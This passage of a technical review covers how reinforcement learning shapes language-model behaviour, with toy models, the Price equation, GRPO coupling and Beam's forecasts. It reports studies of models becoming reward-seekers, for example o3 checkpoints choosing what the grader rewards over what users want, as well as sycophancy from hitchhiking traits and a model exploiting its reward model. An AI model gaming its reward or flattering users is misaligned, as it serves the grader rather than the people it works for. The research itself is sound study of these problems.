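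These calculations use the average gradient. Real training uses a limited sample of answers at each step, and Geodesic's simulations show that chance in the first few steps can decide which of two equal actions wins. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this variation.

Geodesic also applies the model to motives. An AI could complete a task because it wants to help or because it wants the reward, and both motives could produce the same actions in training. Both would then earn the same reward, so the motive that was more common at the start should spread. In the simulations, runs with different mixtures of motives had identical success rates during training but behaved differently in new situations.

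The model has only one task, so nothing can be shared between tasks, and its separate logits rule out any coupling between actions or motives. Geodesic says the model does not prove that language models will behave this way. The post mentions an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which reinforcement learning had similar effects on language models, but those researchers had first trained the models to contain a mixture of motives.

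### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Sharing between tasks is central to *Physics of RL*, a forum post about when training produces a reward-seeker. The post defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually thinks about how to obtain reward, across many tasks, and acts accordingly. A model can score well without doing this. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task without any concept of reward.

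On a given task, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward, $s$ its average score when it does, and $\ell$ its average score when it does not. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell .$$

The post calls $\ell$ the local skill because it may consist of habits that work only on that task. All three quantities can change during training, and each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. If reasoning about reward helps at first, $p$ starts to rise, but the local skill also improves. Once the local skill catches up, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

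Adding more tasks can change which behaviour prevails. If reasoning about reward on one task makes it more likely on others, all the tasks push $p$ in the same direction. Local skills may get little or no boost from other tasks. The post therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the local skills. It also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to prevail, and that this relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

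A simplified version of the race may explain the straight line. In this version, reward-seeking begins with an advantage of 0.5, which decays as $e^{-t}$ while the local skills catch up, and $n$ tasks push reward-seeking $n$ times as hard as one. The total push over the run is then $0.5n$. In the two-logit model, a behaviour that starts at 1% needs a total push of 54, or 108 tasks, to reach one half. From 0.1%, it needs about 1,013 tasks, so cutting the starting share by a factor of ten requires nearly ten times as many tasks. Under the replicator equation, the numbers would be 9 and 14. Variety helps under both equations, but the number of tasks needed depends heavily on which one is used.

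The post assumes that the tendency to seek reward, the local skill and the reward-seeking skill can all transfer between tasks, and that effects from different tasks add up. It also assumes that, within a task, improving one skill does not improve the other. The author calls this "probably pretty unrealistic". For example, a model that has learned to program can use that ability whether or not it is thinking about the grader. If local skills also improved the reward-seeking path, reward-seeking would spread more easily. However, one reader pointed out that the post's model includes no penalty for the extra reasoning, and such a penalty could hold reward-seeking back.

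The general pattern also held in the author's simulations of up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty, learning speed and similarity to one another. But the author rescaled the distances between tasks to make different versions comparable, so the simulations are a poor guide to how many tasks a real training run would need.

*Puria's Shortform* (2026) applies this framework to a proposal that developers remove information about graders from a model's training text. This might make reward-seeking rarer before reinforcement learning begins. But according to Puria, a model that can no longer recognize automated graders might learn to follow instructions to the letter everywhere, including for human users, rather than only when a machine is grading it. Which of these happens depends on how strongly training in graded situations affects behaviour in ungraded ones, and the toy model takes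 the strength of that effect as an input.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes real models more reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader rewarded.

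This method separates two motives that usually lead to the same actions, and comparing within a single run removes many other differences between models. The method measures a change in reward-seeking but does not test the toy model's explanation for that change. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks and hold the rest of the training constant.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, a well-documented open model. Its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks to determine whether answers are correct. Like the original researchers, vigji used synthetic documents to teach each version what different authorities wanted.

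The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and training runs. *Physics of RL* could explain the difference if o3's training was more varied, or if o3 already sought reward more often at the start. This explanation would be hard to test because the two runs differ in so many other ways.

### The Price equation

A behaviour can also spread because it tends to accompany well-rewarded answers, even if it does nothing to earn the reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average value across generations.

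Let $s$ score how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let $T$ be the average score. Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. Then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s],$$

where both averages use the probabilities from before the step. The first term measures selection, meaning that answers with the trait gain or lose probability. The second covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that one can judge from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same score.

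Suppose 30% of a model's answers are long and correct, 20% are short and correct, 10% are long and wrong, and 40% are short and wrong. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and each wrong answer by 0.8. The share of long answers rises from 40% to $0.36 + 0.08 = 44\%$, although the reward doesn't depend on length. The covariance between the multiplier $\omega$ and length (1 for long, 0 for short) is 0.04, which equals this increase.

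Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model learned multiple-choice arithmetic from prompts that also suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They measured sycophancy by checking whether the model's answer changed when they replaced one wrong suggestion with another.

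When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model largely ignored them by the end of training, as it did after training without suggestions. At 50%, the model ended one of three runs following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90% it did so in two of three runs each. In all conditions, the final estimate from the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the three runs.

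They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on mathematics word problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. To keep the scores fixed, they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring. The equation's estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with direct measurements.

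### Accounting and forecasting

These close matches are expected, because the Price equation is an identity. It follows from the definition of an average and holds for any change in the probabilities, so it would fit just as well if the rewards were random. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the model from after the step as well as the one from before it. The small errors come from using a limited sample of answers, so the experiments mainly confirm that the sample was large enough.

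Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the Price equation as an accounting tool and explain that forecasting would require a closed set of equations. In their arithmetic runs with suggestions that were right 75% of the time, the same training procedure produced some models that followed wrong suggestions and one that did not. The Price equation can account for each outcome afterwards, but a closed set of equations would have to predict which one would occur.

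One could try to turn the equation into a forecast by assuming that traits which are correlated with reward spread. Under the replicator equation, a small step changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so

$$\Delta T \approx \eta \operatorname{Cov}(r, s),$$

and the assumption is correct. In the free-logit model, the change also depends on how likely the answer already is, and the covariance becomes

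$$\Delta T \approx \eta \operatorname{Cov}(p\,(r-\bar r),\, s).$$

The replicator equation and training with free logits can change a trait's frequency in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives one correct answer without the trait a probability of 40%. Five correct answers with the trait have 8% each, and ten wrong answers without it have 2% each. Every answer with the trait is correct, so the trait is positively correlated with reward, and the replicator equation predicts that it will spread at an initial rate of $0.08\eta$ per step. With free logits it declines at a rate of about $0.008\eta$, because the logit of the single likely answer rises much faster than the logit of each answer with the trait.

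In a real network, which behaviours spread depends on the full kernel. Soubki and colleagues' simulation with free logits could not show this at the start of training because it gave all 16 possible answers to each prompt the same initial probability. In the experiment on internal features, features that correlated with reward before training generally moved in the expected direction. Most of this change happened within the first three to five steps, but the model kept getting better at the problems after that. The initial correlation generally indicated the direction of the change, but not its size or duration.

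The paper suggests that hitchhiking could be another route to emergent misalignment, although its experiments did not test this. It also proposes subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. An accounting equation can help even here, because it can show during training that selection is spreading a trait before anyone can predict how far the trait will spread.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

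*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has the related aim of measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It introduces a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and tests it on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned trait, they could change that part of the training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

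The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* makes nearly the same prediction, but the two predictions are not fully independent, because van der Weij commented on drafts of the earlier post. Holding computation fixed matters because adding tasks usually also adds training, and a rare behaviour might spread only because training lasted longer.

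A decomposition can identify why a trait spreads even if it can't forecast a training run. Suppose a trait becomes more common on one kind of task because training rewards it on another. Measuring each task's contribution separately would show developers where to intervene. To forecast what the intervention would do, they would also need to know how both contributions will change during training.

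### How penalties on wrong answers can hold back correct ones

In the two-behaviour equations, a push against a wrong answer affects a correct one only through the softmax. When answers share parameters, GRPO can have the same problem as DPO. In a group of eight answers where one is correct and earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ and each wrong answer's is $-1/\sqrt7 \approx -0.38$. The seven negative pushes together are therefore as strong as the positive one.

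Let $a$ be the parameter gradient of the correct answer's log-probability and $\bar b$ the average gradient of the wrong answers. One small step, averaged over the group, changes the correct answer's log-probability by

$$\Delta\log\pi_{\text{correct}} \approx \frac{\sqrt7\,\eta}{8}\,\big(\|a\|^2 - a\cdot\bar b\big).$$

This has the same form as the equation for the preferred answer under DPO. If the inner product is 90% of the squared length of $a$, the correct answer gains only a tenth as much as it would from its own push alone. If the inner product exceeds the squared length, the correct answer becomes less likely, as in likelihood displacement under DPO. Such strong coupling is plausible in mathematics, where a wrong solution may share many steps with a correct one.

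This harm comes from similar steps after the answers diverge. As in preference training, a shared opening does not cause it directly, because the pushes on the opening add up. If all eight answers begin with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence sum to zero. If the correct answer and three wrong ones share an opening, the total push on it is still positive, at $2.65 - 3\times0.38 \approx 1.5$.

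Shrinking every penalty by the same factor is one remedy, but it can overshoot, as a supervised term can in preference training. If $\|a\|^2$ and $\|\bar b\|^2$ are both 1 and the inner product of $a$ and $\bar b$ is 0.9, cutting the penalties by more than 10% makes the wrong answers more likely as well as the right ones.

A more precise method would reduce the penalty only on steps that resemble those in correct answers. This lowers the inner product and keeps the full penalty on the actual mistake. But it has the same weakness as the token masks for preference training, because the remaining penalties still change parameters that the correct answer uses.

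GRPO differs from DPO in two ways that affect how long the problem lasts. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows, whereas GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so its pushes stay strong until all the answers in a group earn the same reward. GRPO also keeps sampling new answers. If training makes a correct answer too rare to appear in most groups, nothing pushes it back up, and it can recover quickly only if it shares enough parameters with answers the model still gives.

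### A forecast from the starting checkpoint

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers tried to predict, before the model's reinforcement learning, which behaviours would become more common. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters.

For each behaviour they measured its share of the answers, $\pi$, and its reward advantage $g$, in units of the standard deviation within a group. They estimated both from a few dozen groups of scored answers at the start of training. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour then follow

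$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that describes how fast the training recipe learns. The developers fitted it on one completed run and reused it for others. They call this a "replicator-type equation", but converting it from log-odds to shares gives

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2,$$

which is the two-logit equation with a different constant. In the replicator equation, the log-odds would grow at a steady rate however rare the behaviour was.

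A second equation predicts the average reward, $R$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R ,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Learning stops when all the answers in each group score the same, since none of them is then better than the others.

Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the different components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, accounting for about 62% of their variation. A simpler prediction based only on the pass@k ceiling, the score a model could reach if only the best of several attempts counted, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%. Unlike the Price equation, the first prediction could have failed, because it used only measurements from before training, apart from one fitted constant.

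The behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. The developers used it to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted habits, such as rigid templates and unnecessary formatting. This is a practical success for a model with very few variables, but the predicted direction depends only on the sign of $g$, because every other factor in the equation is positive. Any model in which better-rewarded behaviours spread, including the replicator equation, would have predicted the same directions.

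Telling the two equations apart would require comparing how quickly rare behaviours spread. Halving a small starting share roughly doubles the time to reach one half in the two-logit model, but adds only about 0.7 units of time in the replicator equation. A decision by Reflection AI suggests that rare behaviours do spread slowly. The developers wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer, which it rarely did at first. They therefore taught it to decline through supervised fine-tuning, with about two refusals for every correct answer, before rewarding it for doing so in reinforcement learning. A higher starting share helps in both equations, but it helps a lot only in the two-logit model.

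The starting score alone was not enough to predict how a run would go. When the developers rewrote some of the supervised data to make the model's reasoning more concise and less formulaic, its initial conversation score did not change, but the score rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. The reward equation could account for this if the rewritten data made the answers in each group vary more in quality. Otherwise, the two versions of the model must have differed in something the equation omits, such as how easily training moved their outputs in the rewarded direction.

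Forecasting reward is also different from forecasting quality. In an early version of the conversation training, the model's score in a separate evaluation peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model. The developers had to collect new human judgements regularly, partly because the qualities that mattered most to people changed as the model improved. A reward advantage measured at the start may therefore be out of date later in the run.

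Finally, the behaviour equation describes one share and has no term for effects between tasks. In some of Beam's training tasks, a simulated user withheld information the model had to ask for. Afterwards, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by adding two graders to the conversation training. One penalized needless content, such as extra questions, and the other penalized answers that held back what the user had asked for.
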